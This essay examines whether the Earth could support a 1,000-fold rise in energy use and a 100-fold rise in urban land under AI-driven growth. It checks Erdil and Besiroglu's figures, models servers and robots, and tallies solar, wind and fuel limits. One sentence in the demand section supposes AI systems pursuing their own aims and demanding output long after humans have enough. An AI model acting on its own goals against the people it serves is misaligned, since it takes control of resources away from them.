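# Could the Earth support a 1,000-fold rise in energy use and a 100-fold rise in urban land?

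## The claim that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and urban land 100-fold

Every economy needs energy and land, and the Earth has a limited amount of each. Economists usually explain modern growth by the supply of workers, machines and ideas, and give energy and land a smaller role. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make energy and land more important. If AI systems and robots did nearly all the work that people do now, a shortage of workers would no longer hold output back, and production might expand until it reached a physical limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that there is room for about 1,000 times present energy use and about 100 times present urban land.

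Their reasoning starts from a difference between workers and machines. A factory owner can spend this year's earnings on another machine but not on a larger population, because people decide for themselves how many children to have. Growth theorists therefore call machines "accumulable" and labour "non-accumulable". Labour is also the largest input. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu put its share of world output at 65 to 70%. An AI system that can stand in for a worker makes labour accumulable too, because output can buy chips and robots, which produce more output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the speed of that loop from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and concluded that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its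 physical output about once a year.

Many economists doubt that growth on this scale will happen. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, opinions range from less than 2% added to American GDP over ten years to world growth above 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that explosive growth would be restrained by "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest. That dispute is about whether automation would speed up growth so much, while the question about energy and land assumes that it would and concerns what happens next.

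### Terms and units

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product (the world's total output, adjusted for inflation) exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare output with its earlier peak so that recoveries don't count, such as output doubling when peace restores what a war had halved. The 30% threshold matches the one in Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and is about ten times the usual growth rate of rich countries.

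*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from a world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules). Power, the rate of energy use, is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing the annual demand by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average power of 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW), which is 2,500 watts for each of eight billion people. A thousand times as much would be 20,000 TW, or 20 petawatts (PW).

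Such totals count primary energy, the energy people take from nature before power stations and engines lose part of it. A power station that burns 100 joules of coal to deliver 40 joules of electricity adds 100 joules to the total.

Headroom is the factor by which use of a resource could rise before reaching a stated limit. Economists often give it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The table shows what three multiples of present energy use amount to, and how long steady growth would take to reach them if energy use grew as fast as output.

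| Multiple of present use | Average power | Energy per year | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 TW | 6,330 EJ | 78 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 PW | 63,300 EJ | 156 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 20 PW | 633,000 EJ | 234 | 26 |

At the ordinary rate of growth, energy use would reach a limit of 1,000 times its present level in the 23rd century. At the explosive rate, it would get there within 20 to 30 years of the start of that growth.

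### The estimate itself

The figures come from section 3.2 of the paper, where Erdil and Besiroglu answer an objection. Their models predict explosive growth when output can buy more of everything that production needs. But if production needs something that output cannot buy, such as land, growth might stall early, however many machine workers there are. They accept that some limit of this sort must exist, but argue that it matters only if it takes effect soon enough to keep growth under 30% a year.

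For energy, they compare the sunlight that hits the Earth, 4.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts on average, with human energy use, which they put at about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts:

$$\frac{4.4\times10^{16}}{4\times10^{13}} = 1{,}100$$

This is the basis for the claim that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude. Both inputs need checking, and the second is about double the usual 20 TW. For land, the paper compares 1.5 million km² of urban and built-up land with 100 million km² of habitable land. The ratio is 67, which the paper rounds to two orders of magnitude.

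To get from there to output, they assume no gains in efficiency, so that an economy 50 times larger would use 50 times the energy and 50 times the urban land. The room for output is then whichever headroom is smaller. In symbols, with $H_E$ and $H_L$ for the headroom in energy and land, and $e$ and $l$ for the factors by which the energy and land needed per unit of output change:

$$\text{room for output} = \min\left(\frac{H_E}{e},\ \frac{H_L}{l}\right)$$

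With $e = l = 1$ this is the smaller of 1,100 and 67. On the paper's figures, then, land runs out first, and energy becomes the limit only if the economy uses land about 16 times more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the result as at least two orders of magnitude of room for gross world product, which slightly overstates it, since two orders of magnitude would be 100 rather than 67.

They add that this room would permit explosive growth if the move to full automation took 20 years or less. That claim holds up, though it is a bit loose too. Hundredfold growth spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, and 67-fold growth is 23%, both below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But nobody expects the growth to be even, and a single year above 30% meets the definition.

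In section 3.9, on fundamental physical limits, Erdil and Besiroglu put humanity's share of the energy reaching the Earth at about 0.01%, whereas the figures in section 3.2 imply 0.09%. They then suppose that computers on Earth could perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a year. A human brain performs about 10<sup>23</sup> a year on the estimate they use, so the computers could run 10<sup>17</sup> simulated workers, some ten million times the present population. If each worker also needed as much energy as a person uses today, the room for growth would shrink to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. In this calculation, the goods and services for each worker use far more energy than the computation does.

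Others have done similar arithmetic and reached similarly optimistic conclusions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also use the 0.01% share, and calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise primary energy use 100-fold. Binder thinks that natural resources alone would not stop an industrial explosion, and names oil as the only one that would truly run short. Besiroglu was a little more cautious about energy when he spoke to Hear This Idea a year after the paper. He said energy use could grow by two or three orders of magnitude, because equipment would never catch all the sunlight. For land, he repeated the figure of about 1% in use and mentioned the oceans as a large extra area. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the energy estimates rest on the same comparison between sunlight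 and present use.

### From 40% to "unlikely"

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to judge the objection without looking at any particular resource, from the historical record alone. The growth rate of the world economy has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, since the agricultural era. Along the way one bottleneck appeared: population stopped growing in step with output. They treat this as one event in 1.5 orders of magnitude of acceleration and ask how likely another is within the next one. A version of Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event from very few past cases, gives

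$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 1/1.5} = 40\%$$

This estimate is fragile because it rests on a single event and depends on how one measures the past. In the interview, Besiroglu spoke of accelerations of maybe one order of magnitude before a halt. Using 1 instead of 1.5 orders of magnitude raises the estimate to 50%, while using 2 lowers it to 33%.

They conclude that limits of this kind are "unlikely" to block explosive growth (defined in their appendix as a probability of 10 to 33%), partly because land and energy use have so much room to grow. They also point to China, where output has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in the best years, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be only double a rate already reached. They think growth could still accelerate even if doubling the accumulable inputs fell well short of doubling output (their threshold for this, 0.68, depends on how quickly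 new ideas become harder to find). Even if the objection were sound, the switch from human to machine workers could produce explosive growth for a while. But they admit that the detailed evidence is "somewhat ambiguous", and that the acceleration might stop before growth reached 30% a year.

That verdict requires far less than 1,000-fold growth. Ten years of growth at 30% a year would multiply output by about 14. If the true headroom were only tenfold, the world could still have almost nine years of explosive growth before reaching the limit, and Erdil and Besiroglu would be right on the question they set out to judge. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if the headroom figures were badly wrong, so it isn't evidence for those figures.

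### What has to be true

The estimate depends on five premises if it is read as a claim about what the Earth could support. Erdil and Besiroglu do not list them in this form.

1. The energy and land that the economy needs rise no faster than its output.
2. Enough energy arrives, in a form that people can collect.
3. People can use that energy without making the Earth uninhabitable.
4. Enough land exists for the buildings and for the equipment that collects the energy.
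5. Industry can build the power plants and factories in time.

The paper openly assumes that energy use rises in proportion to output. That would be cautious if economies kept using less energy per unit of output as they grew richer, as they have tended to do, but an economy of machines might use more. In Binder's model of the fastest possible growth, the economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and very few consumer services. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes energy use among its signs of an economic take-off, on the view that rapid growth from automation would probably be energy intensive even if AI systems became much more efficient. If each unit of output took twice as much energy, room for a 1,100-fold rise in energy use would allow only a 550-fold rise in output.

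The paper gives figures for only two of its premises, energy supply and land, and treats them separately. But the two can compete, because a solar farm on land takes up ground that could be used for a city.

The premise about a habitable Earth does not appear in the paper. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so a 1,000-fold rise in use would produce a great deal of heat. The interviewer on Hear This Idea came close to raising this when he asked how much power people could generate "before crazy things start happening". Besiroglu replied with the sunlight figures and the prospects for efficiency, and the conversation moved on. Nachtrieb and Smith include heat among their limits to growth, but they set the limit at a surface temperature of 100 °C, the boiling point of water, which doesn't indicate how much heat people could live with.

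Erdil and Besiroglu discuss how fast the stock of physical capital in general could grow, but not how long it would take to build the plant for 20 PW.

"Feasible" can mean that the resource exists, that people could use it and go on living on Earth, or that they could build the equipment within decades. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply 1,000 times present energy use for 25 million years. By that estimate, the growth in energy use is feasible in the first sense. But fusion would add heat that the planet does not now have to shed, and nobody yet runs a fusion power station. The ratios in section 3.2 of Erdil and Besiroglu, if the inputs are right, also establish feasibility only in the first sense, that the energy and the land exist.

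The paper leaves these figures open to question. Among the open questions at the end, it notes that the limits on land and energy seem to lie at least some orders of magnitude away, and then asks, "Is this analysis flawed?"

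## How much energy an AI-run economy would use

World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 exajoules for the first time, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of 19 TW. If energy use kept growing at 1.7% a year, a 1,000-fold rise would take about 410 years.

Fossil fuels supply 86% of this energy, and burning them wastes roughly two-thirds of what they contain, based on figures in Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. An economy that ran on solar electricity would avoid most of that loss, so it could do 1,000 times as much useful work as today's economy on well under 20 PW.

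AI runs on electricity. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of it in 2025, an average of 3.3 TW, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency (IEA) expects electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. It forecasts 33,600 TWh in 2030 (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*) and expects consumption to nearly double by 2050 (Industrial Info Resources, *IEA Report*). That is about one doubling in 25 years, and a 1,000-fold rise would take about ten doublings. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, found that the agency's main scenarios had changed little in a year, despite the disruption of oil and gas supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. Those scenarios differ in the energy and climate policies that governments follow, not in how much of the world's work machines do.

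Data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, used an estimated 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW, thousandths of a terawatt), or 1.7% of the world's electricity and 0.3% of its primary energy. The agency projects 950 TWh for 2030, about half of it in centres built for AI. Consumption in those AI centres rose by 50% in 2025 alone, because more people used AI and used it for heavier work, such as generating video. This outweighed the fall in the energy needed for a given AI task, which has been at least tenfold a year. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 but only a small share of the growth worldwide, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

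Even the 2030 figure would have to grow about 185,000-fold to reach 20 PW. If data centres' power use kept doubling every five years after 2030, that would take until the 2110s.

The IEA also estimated that if AI made the economy grow faster, the world would use 1 to 4% more energy in 2035 than it would otherwise. The agency expects most of the extra growth to come in office work and other services in rich countries, where additional output needs little energy. That is reasonable if AI is a tool for office workers, but the estimate doesn't cover an economy in which robots also dig the mines and build the factories.

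### Replacing the present workforce

Binder's assumptions about servers and robots let us work out how much extra power we would need if machines took over every job that exists today and the economy otherwise stayed the same size.

He takes a current server with eight AI chips, which draws about 12 kW and performs about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> low-precision operations a second. For the brain he relies on Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated for Open Philanthropy in 2020 that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does. (Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the brain is about three times higher.) One server could then do the thinking of 30 people at once. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while an employee works about 2,000, so it replaces about 130 workers:

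$$30\times\frac{8{,}760}{2{,}000}\approx 130 \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000\ \text{W}}{130}\approx 92\ \text{W per worker}$$

The world has about 3.5 billion workers. At 92 W per worker, the computing needed to replace them would draw 0.32 TW, nearly six times what all data centres use now.

Replacing people who do physical work takes robots as well as AI. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot draws about 1 kW and works almost around the clock, so it replaces about four people. If all 3.5 billion workers had to be replaced by robots, it would take about 900 million of them, drawing 0.9 TW. That is an overestimate, since many workers sit at desks.

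Computers and robots together would use 1.2 TW. This is more than a third of present electricity use, but only 6% of the 19 TW of primary energy used today. The estimate adds nothing for the trucks, furnaces and machine tools that human workers operate, because the 19 TW already includes them. The 1.2 TW does not include the energy needed to make the servers and robots and to replace them as they wear out.

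The least certain number in this estimate is the computing power needed to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a factor of 10,000. That is how much would be enough with good software, and the first AI systems able to do a given job may need much more. The energy the robots use stays the same across the range, but the energy used for computing changes a great deal.

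| | Low end | Central | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a second to match a brain | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Computing power per worker replaced | 0.9 W | 92 W | 9.2 kW |
| Computing for 3.5 billion workers | 0.003 TW | 0.32 TW | 32 TW |
| Computing and robots together | 0.9 TW | 1.2 TW | 33 TW |
| Share of present primary energy | 5% | 6% | 170% |

At the high end, the computers alone would need ten times the world's present electricity supply, which is more energy than people now use for all purposes. Building that many power plants would be a huge job, but total energy use would rise less than threefold, from 19 TW to 52 TW. Erdil and Besiroglu's 1,100-fold headroom in energy would then allow about a 400-fold rise in output.

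The cost of electricity wouldn't discourage anyone from using machine workers either. Running one brain-equivalent for an hour takes 0.4 kilowatt-hours on the central estimate, which costs about 4 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the high estimate it would cost $4, still far below the $30 an hour that Binder uses for human labour.

So automating the existing economy would take little extra energy under central assumptions and a few times present use under pessimistic ones. Energy use could rise 1,000-fold only if the economy multiplied, with hundreds or thousands of times as many mines, factories and machines. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy grew 14-fold over the last 75 years while energy demand grew sixfold. Nobody can know whether that relation would hold over a much longer range, but if it did, output would have to grow about 26,000-fold for energy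 use to grow 1,000-fold. Binder's fastest-growing economy would need less growth in output because it emphasizes metals and machinery.

### What 20 PW would run

A total of 20 PW is 2.4 megawatts (MW) for each of 8.2 billion people. The average American now uses roughly 10 kW in all forms, so each person would have as much as about 240 Americans use now. A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, so a household of five, with 12 MW, could run a small one.

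The simplest picture of an AI-run economy is a thousand copies of today's economy, with machines in place of the workers. Together, the copies would use about 20 PW and have 3.5 trillion machine workers, about 430 for every living person.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced how leading figures in AI picture the future, reached much larger numbers in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He started with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, and supposed that people could harvest 5 or 10% of it, which would give each person at least a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole human body on 100. If machines were as efficient as biology, a million watts would power either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots, but not both.

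Shulman valued the 50,000 brain-equivalents at more than $50 billion a year for each person, assuming skilled work costs $100 an hour, as it often does in the United States. At that rate, the total is actually about $44 billion. A bigger problem is that the price of skilled work would not stay at $100 an hour if everybody had 50,000 tireless experts.

Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a similar estimate for robots. If each humanoid robot used 100 W, 5% of the same sunlight could power 10<sup>14</sup> of them, about 12,000 per person. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 at the time, so the number could grow a billionfold. The researchers expect energy rather than materials to set the limit, because the human body is a very capable machine made mostly of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

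Both calculations assume that machines are as efficient as brains and bodies, but Binder's server uses 400 W for each brain-equivalent, 20 times what a brain uses. A million watts would therefore run 2,500 brain-equivalents instead of 50,000, or 25 at the high end of Carlsmith's range. On Binder's figures, a robot needs 1 kW for its body and 400 W for its computing, so the power for Forethought's 10<sup>14</sup> robots would run only 7 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

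However, the comparison is a bit unfair to machines, because a brain draws 20 W all year but its owner works for only a quarter of that time. Per hour of work, the server uses about five times as much energy as a brain, and the robot about three times as much as a body. Chips are still improving, and biology proves that greater efficiency is physically possible. So the assumption is optimistic about present technology but not unrealistic, if Carlsmith's central estimate is about right.

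A more serious problem is that these budgets count only the energy that runs the workers themselves and leave out the energy their work requires. The 8.2 billion human bodies alive today run on about 0.8 TW, only 4% of the energy that people use. The rest heats buildings, moves vehicles, smelts metal and so on. Today's economy uses about 5.4 kW per worker, and if each machine worker needed that much, a million watts would support fewer than 200. That estimate is too pessimistic, because robots don't need heated homes or take holidays, but robots that make steel would still need furnaces. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours describes each person as having the equivalent of a team of hundreds of machine "people", which fits today's ratio of energy use to workers much better than 50,000 does.

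The table compares these ways of using the energy. The workers in its third column work 2,000 hours a year, as people do, while the brain-equivalents run continuously.

| Multiple of present energy use | Power per person | Machine workers per person, in copies of today's economy | Brain-equivalents per person, all power to Binder's servers | Brain-equivalents per person at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
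| 10 | 24 kW | 4 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 240 kW | 43 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 MW | 430 | 6,000 | 120,000 |

### Who would want so much output

Firms make things because somebody will eventually want to buy them. A reader of Binder's analysis therefore objected that an economy under human control could grow only as fast as people wanted more, and asked who would buy a car every other day. The objection concerns whether energy use would rise 1,000-fold, which is a separate question from whether the Earth could support it. Still, if nobody would want 20 PW, the limit would matter little in practice.

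The historical record gives the objection some support. Over the 75 years covered by the Energy Institute's comparison, energy demand rose sixfold and world population more than tripled, so energy use per person less than doubled, while output per person more than quadrupled. As people grew richer, they spent much of the extra money on things that take little energy.

Even so, a tenfold rise is easy to imagine. It would give everyone 24 kW, a little over twice what an average American uses, and billions of people would gladly live like that. A 100-fold rise might follow if private aircraft became as common as cars, or if people each wanted dozens of machine assistants and the factories to supply them. A 1,000-fold rise would give each person 2.4 MW, and it is much harder to see what an ordinary person would do with that much.

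In response to the general feeling that a 1,000-fold rise is too large, Shulman points out that physical production has already grown by more than that. About 10 million people once lived on the Earth with little more than stone axes, and today eight billion people produce an enormous amount of stuff. But population growth alone accounts for a factor of 800 in that comparison. Few people expect the human population to multiply like that again, so nearly all of the next 1,000-fold rise would have to come from higher use per person or from something other than personal consumption.

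Military and economic rivalry is the most likely candidate. Binder compares two countries with economies of equal size, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it reinvests everything it makes. One does so, while the other reinvests half and consumes the rest. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. 80,000 Hours warns that a country that held back could lose its power to rivals whose economies had grown 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold. A government that feared this would have reason to build mines, factories and weapons even without consumer demand for them, and it could never be sure it had enough, because that would depend on how much its rivals had. Companies competing for market share face a milder version of the same pressure.

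This reply shows only that it's possible for demand to outrun what consumers want. The reader who raised the objection answered that an endless arms race is a special scenario, not the normal course of economic growth. That seems fair. To drive energy use up 1,000-fold, the rivalry would have to last through ten doublings without either side winning or the two agreeing to stop. If each doubling took a year or two, as Binder's growth rates suggest, the rivalry would have to last 10 to 20 years, which is shorter than the Cold War.

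The objection also assumes that people decide what the machines make. AI systems that owned property or pursued their own aims could demand more output long after every human had enough.

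## How much power sunlight and other sources can supply

Erdil and Besiroglu got their 1,100-fold headroom in energy by dividing 4.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts of sunlight by 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of human use. Both figures are wrong in ways that understate the headroom. The calculation also treats all the sunlight that hits the planet as usable energy, a larger error that overstates the headroom.

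### Checking the two figures

The sunlight figure comes from NASA's *The Balance of Power in the Earth-Sun System* (2015), a fact sheet that dates from 2005. NASA states that every square metre of the Earth receives about 342 watts of solar energy, averaged over a year, for a total of 4.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. The average is about right, but the total doesn't follow from it.

At the Earth's distance, the Sun delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that directly faces it. Wild (2020), in *The global energy balance as represented in CMIP6 climate models*, explains how this relates to the average. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with an area of πR², or 1.275 × 10<sup>14</sup> m². But the planet is a sphere, and its surface is four times as large as the disc. The average over the whole surface, day and night, is therefore a quarter of 1,361 watts, or 340. Multiplying the full intensity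 by the disc gives the same total as multiplying the average by the whole surface:

$$1{,}361\times1.275\times10^{14} = 340\times5.10\times10^{14} = 1.74\times10^{17}\ \text{W}$$

NASA's total matches neither of these. It is what one gets by multiplying the average by the disc:

$$342\times1.275\times10^{14} = 4.4\times10^{16}\ \text{W}$$

The fact sheet's total seems to have been divided by four twice, which is an arithmetic error rather than a scientific disagreement. BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives 175 PW, and the intensity of 1,360 watts per square meter in NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* gives almost the same total. The fact sheet also equates the solar power reaching Earth with the output of 44 million large power plants, but the number should be about 174 million.

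For energy use, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Our World in Data, a website that collects global statistics, but they don't show how they got 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, take a total for 2022 from the same website, 180,000 TWh of primary energy. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 20.5 TW, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, half the paper's figure. With both inputs corrected, the ratio is

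$$\frac{1.74\times10^{17}}{2\times10^{13}} = 8{,}700$$

People use about 0.0115% as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight, so the paper's figure of 0.01% in section 3.9 is right and the 0.09% implied by section 3.2 is wrong.

### From sunlight to electricity

That sunlight is 8,700 times present energy use, so it would be more than enough for a 1,000-fold rise if people could use all of it. The table shows how much remains at each stage, ending with the electricity that panels could produce, and uses Wild's figures for the atmosphere. The last column compares each total with present energy use of 20 TW.

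| Step | Average per m² | Total | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 340 W | 174 PW | 8,700 |
| Lost: air and clouds reflect it into space | 75 W | 38 PW | |
| Lost: air and clouds absorb it | 80 W | 41 PW | |
| Sunlight at the surface, land and sea | 185 W | 94 PW | 4,700 |
| Sunlight on land only | 185 W | 27 PW | 1,400 |
| Electricity from land at 25% efficiency | 46 W | 6.8 PW | 340 |

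Satellites measure about 100 watts of reflected sunlight per square metre. The table lists only 75 because the other 25 reflect off the ground, and panels would catch that light first. Scientists know quite well how much sunlight reaches the surface. Three recent estimates that Wild collected, using different methods, lie between 185 and 187 watts per square metre. Individual climate models differ by up to 21 watts, but even an error that large would matter much less than where the panels are put.

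Land makes up 29% of the Earth's surface and receives about the same sunlight per square metre as the sea. If 25%-efficient panels covered all of it, including Antarctica, the Amazon and every city, they would produce 6.8 PW, about 340 times present energy use. Binder's figure is similar, at 6 PW. Real solar farms produce much less per square metre of ground, partly because there are gaps between the rows of panels.

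At the same efficiency, generating 20 PW would take 430 million km² of panels, or 85% of the planet's surface. Panels covering the whole planet would produce about 1,180 times present energy use, which is coincidentally close to the paper's figure of 1,100. Panels covering all the land but none of the ocean would produce about 340 times present use, so the paper's figure is about three times too high for that case. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu spoke of two or three orders of magnitude, which is closer, since a factor of 340 is about two and a half.

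A tenfold rise in energy use, to 200 TW, would take 4.3 million km² of solar panels, about the area of the European Union. A 100-fold rise would take 43 million km², or 29% of the land or 12% of the oceans. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 100-fold rise would take less than 2% of the oceans, which is correct for sunlight above the atmosphere but too low after losses in the air and in the panels.

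The losses also affect the calculations by Shulman and Forethought, who supposed that people could harvest 5 or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Five per cent is about 9 PW. People would have to cover all the Earth's land with panels of 32% efficiency to produce that much on land, and no full-size panel in existence is that efficient. Ten per cent is 17 PW and would require covering a large part of the ocean as well.

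Solar panels on the ocean are physically possible, since floating panels already work on lakes and reservoirs. But storms and salt make the open sea much harder on equipment, and the power would need long cables to reach shore. Panels covering most of the ocean would also shade the plankton that marine life depends on.

### How much better solar cells could get

Light comes in packets called photons, and a photon needs a minimum energy to free an electron in a solar cell. Photons below that minimum free no electrons, and those above it lose their excess energy as heat. The cell also emits a little light of its own. Because of these losses, a cell that uses one material can convert at most 33.7% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, a ceiling known as the Shockley–Queisser limit. Silicon, used in nearly all panels today, has a lower ceiling of about 29%.

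Silicon cells are already close to that. *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (pv magazine, 2026), which summarizes tables that Martin Green's group at the University of New South Wales has kept since 1993, lists records of 28.1% for a large silicon cell and 26.4% for a complete 1.9 m² panel. A panel is less efficient than its cells because its frame and the gaps between cells collect no light. The 25% used in the calculations above is therefore just under the laboratory record for a silicon panel. In the field, heat, dust and wiring would reduce output by another tenth or more.

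A tandem cell gets past the single-material limit by putting a second material, usually a crystal called a perovskite, on top of the silicon. The top layer absorbs the energetic blue light and lets the red light through to the silicon. The trade magazine pv Europe puts the theoretical efficiency limit of this combination at up to 43%. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi raised its record for a tandem cell from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in 2026, but the best large tandem panel in Green's tables converts only 29.4% of the sunlight it receives.

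More layers reduce the losses further, because each layer can match a narrower band of colours. A stack of infinitely many layers would convert about 68% of ordinary sunlight. Lenses or mirrors that concentrate the light could raise this to about 87%, but they can't focus light that clouds and haze have scattered, and they have to follow the Sun across the sky.

| Panels | Efficiency | Electricity from all land | Multiple of present use | Share of Earth's surface needed for 20 PW |
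|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure used above | 25% | 6.8 PW | 340 | 85% |
| Best large tandem panel | 29.4% | 8.0 PW | 400 | 72% |
| Limit for one material | 33.7% | 9.2 PW | 460 | 63% |
| Limit for perovskite on silicon | 43% | 11.8 PW | 590 | 49% |
| Limit for infinitely many layers | 68% | 18.6 PW | 930 | 31% |

Even the perfect cell in the last row would supply slightly less than 20 PW on land. So no improvement in flat panels can deliver a 1,000-fold rise from land alone, if we compare solar electricity with today's primary energy.

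That comparison somewhat understates solar power's potential, because solar avoids most of the waste in burning fuel. The think tank Ember estimates, in a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, that two-thirds of today's energy supply is wasted as heat. The remaining third is about 6.4 TW, and 1,000 times that is 6.4 PW, slightly less than panels on all land could produce at 25% efficiency. Electric machines and the batteries needed for power at night would also lose some energy, so the useful energy from those panels would be lower than their output. Still, panels on all land could supply roughly a 1,000-fold rise in useful energy, though they would fall well short of a 1,000-fold rise in energy use as statisticians count it.

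The difference between these two readings matters less if growth is explosive. At 30% a year, energy use would go from 340 to 1,000 times its present level in about four years.

### Wind, rivers, tides and the Earth's heat

Most other renewable sources are sunlight at second hand, and nature has already lost most of the energy along the way.

The Sun heats the tropics more than the poles, and the difference drives the winds. Friction removes about 2 watts of wind energy per square metre of the Earth's surface, and sunlight replaces it. Over the whole planet, that is about 1 PW, or 50 times present energy use. Turbines could never capture all of it, because they slow the air that drives them, and much of the energy is high above any tower. Wind might supply a tenfold rise in energy use, with some change to the weather, but it could not supply a 100-fold rise.

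Rivers carry far less energy. About 45,000 km³ of water runs off the land each year, and the average height of the land is about 800 metres. If all that water fell from the average height to the sea through perfect turbines, the power would be

$$\frac{4.5\times10^{16}\ \text{kg}\times9.8\ \text{m/s}^2\times800\ \text{m}}{3.16\times10^{7}\ \text{s}} \approx 11\ \text{TW}$$

That is about half of what people use now, and no dam system could get near it.

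Energy Education's *Earth's energy flow* puts the power of the tides at about 3 TW and the heat that flows out through the Earth's crust at about 44 TW. Most of this heat comes from radioactive decay inside the planet, which Balbi and Lingam put at 0.074 watts per square metre, or 38 TW in total. A steady geothermal supply could therefore provide no more than twice present energy use, and much less as electricity, because power stations convert only a small part of such low-temperature heat.

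People could also use up the heat in the Earth's rock like a fuel, drawing it out faster than the Earth replaces it. The temperature of the crust rises by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth, and a cubic metre of rock releases roughly 2.5 million joules for each degree it cools. The top 10 km under all the land would therefore release about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules if cooled to the surface temperature, enough to supply heat at 20 PW for about 700 years. But people would have to drill through nearly all of that rock to extract it, and most of the heat is at too low a temperature to generate much electricity.

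### How long the fuels would last

Fuels are limited by how much of them exists, so the table gives rough figures for how long each would last if it alone supplied 100 or 1,000 times present energy use. The figures count heat, as statistics of primary energy do. Power stations turn about a third of this heat into electricity, so 20 PW of heat from fuel provides much less electricity than 20 PW from solar panels.

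| Fuel | Energy (joules) | Lasts at 100 times | Lasts at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, reserves | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 months | 1 month |
| Fossil fuels, all known resources | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 years | 8 months |
| Uranium in known deposits, present reactors | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| Uranium in known deposits, breeder reactors | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 years | 1 year |
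| Uranium in seawater, present reactors | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 34 years | 3 years |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5,800 years | 580 years |
| Lithium in known deposits, for fusion | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 40 years | 4 years |
| Lithium in seawater, for fusion | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 90,000 years | 9,000 years |
| Deuterium in seawater, for fusion | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 250 million years | 25 million years |

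The fossil fuel rows start from the Energy Institute's figures for 2025. Fossil fuels provided 86% of the 600 exajoules of energy supplied, and the energy sector emitted 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contains 9.8 billion tonnes of carbon. Fossil fuels therefore provided about 53 billion joules per tonne of carbon emitted. Reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably extract now, hold about a trillion tonnes of carbon, and all known resources hold at least 7.5 trillion.

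Fossil fuels could still power the early part of an explosion in energy use. If the world used nothing else and its energy use grew by 30% a year, the reserves would last about 12 years, by which time use would be 24 times the present level. The larger resources would last about 20 years, by which time use would be about 170 times the present level. But this would be a terrible plan because of the carbon it would add to the atmosphere. At 100 times present use, people would release 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon a year, more than the air now contains.

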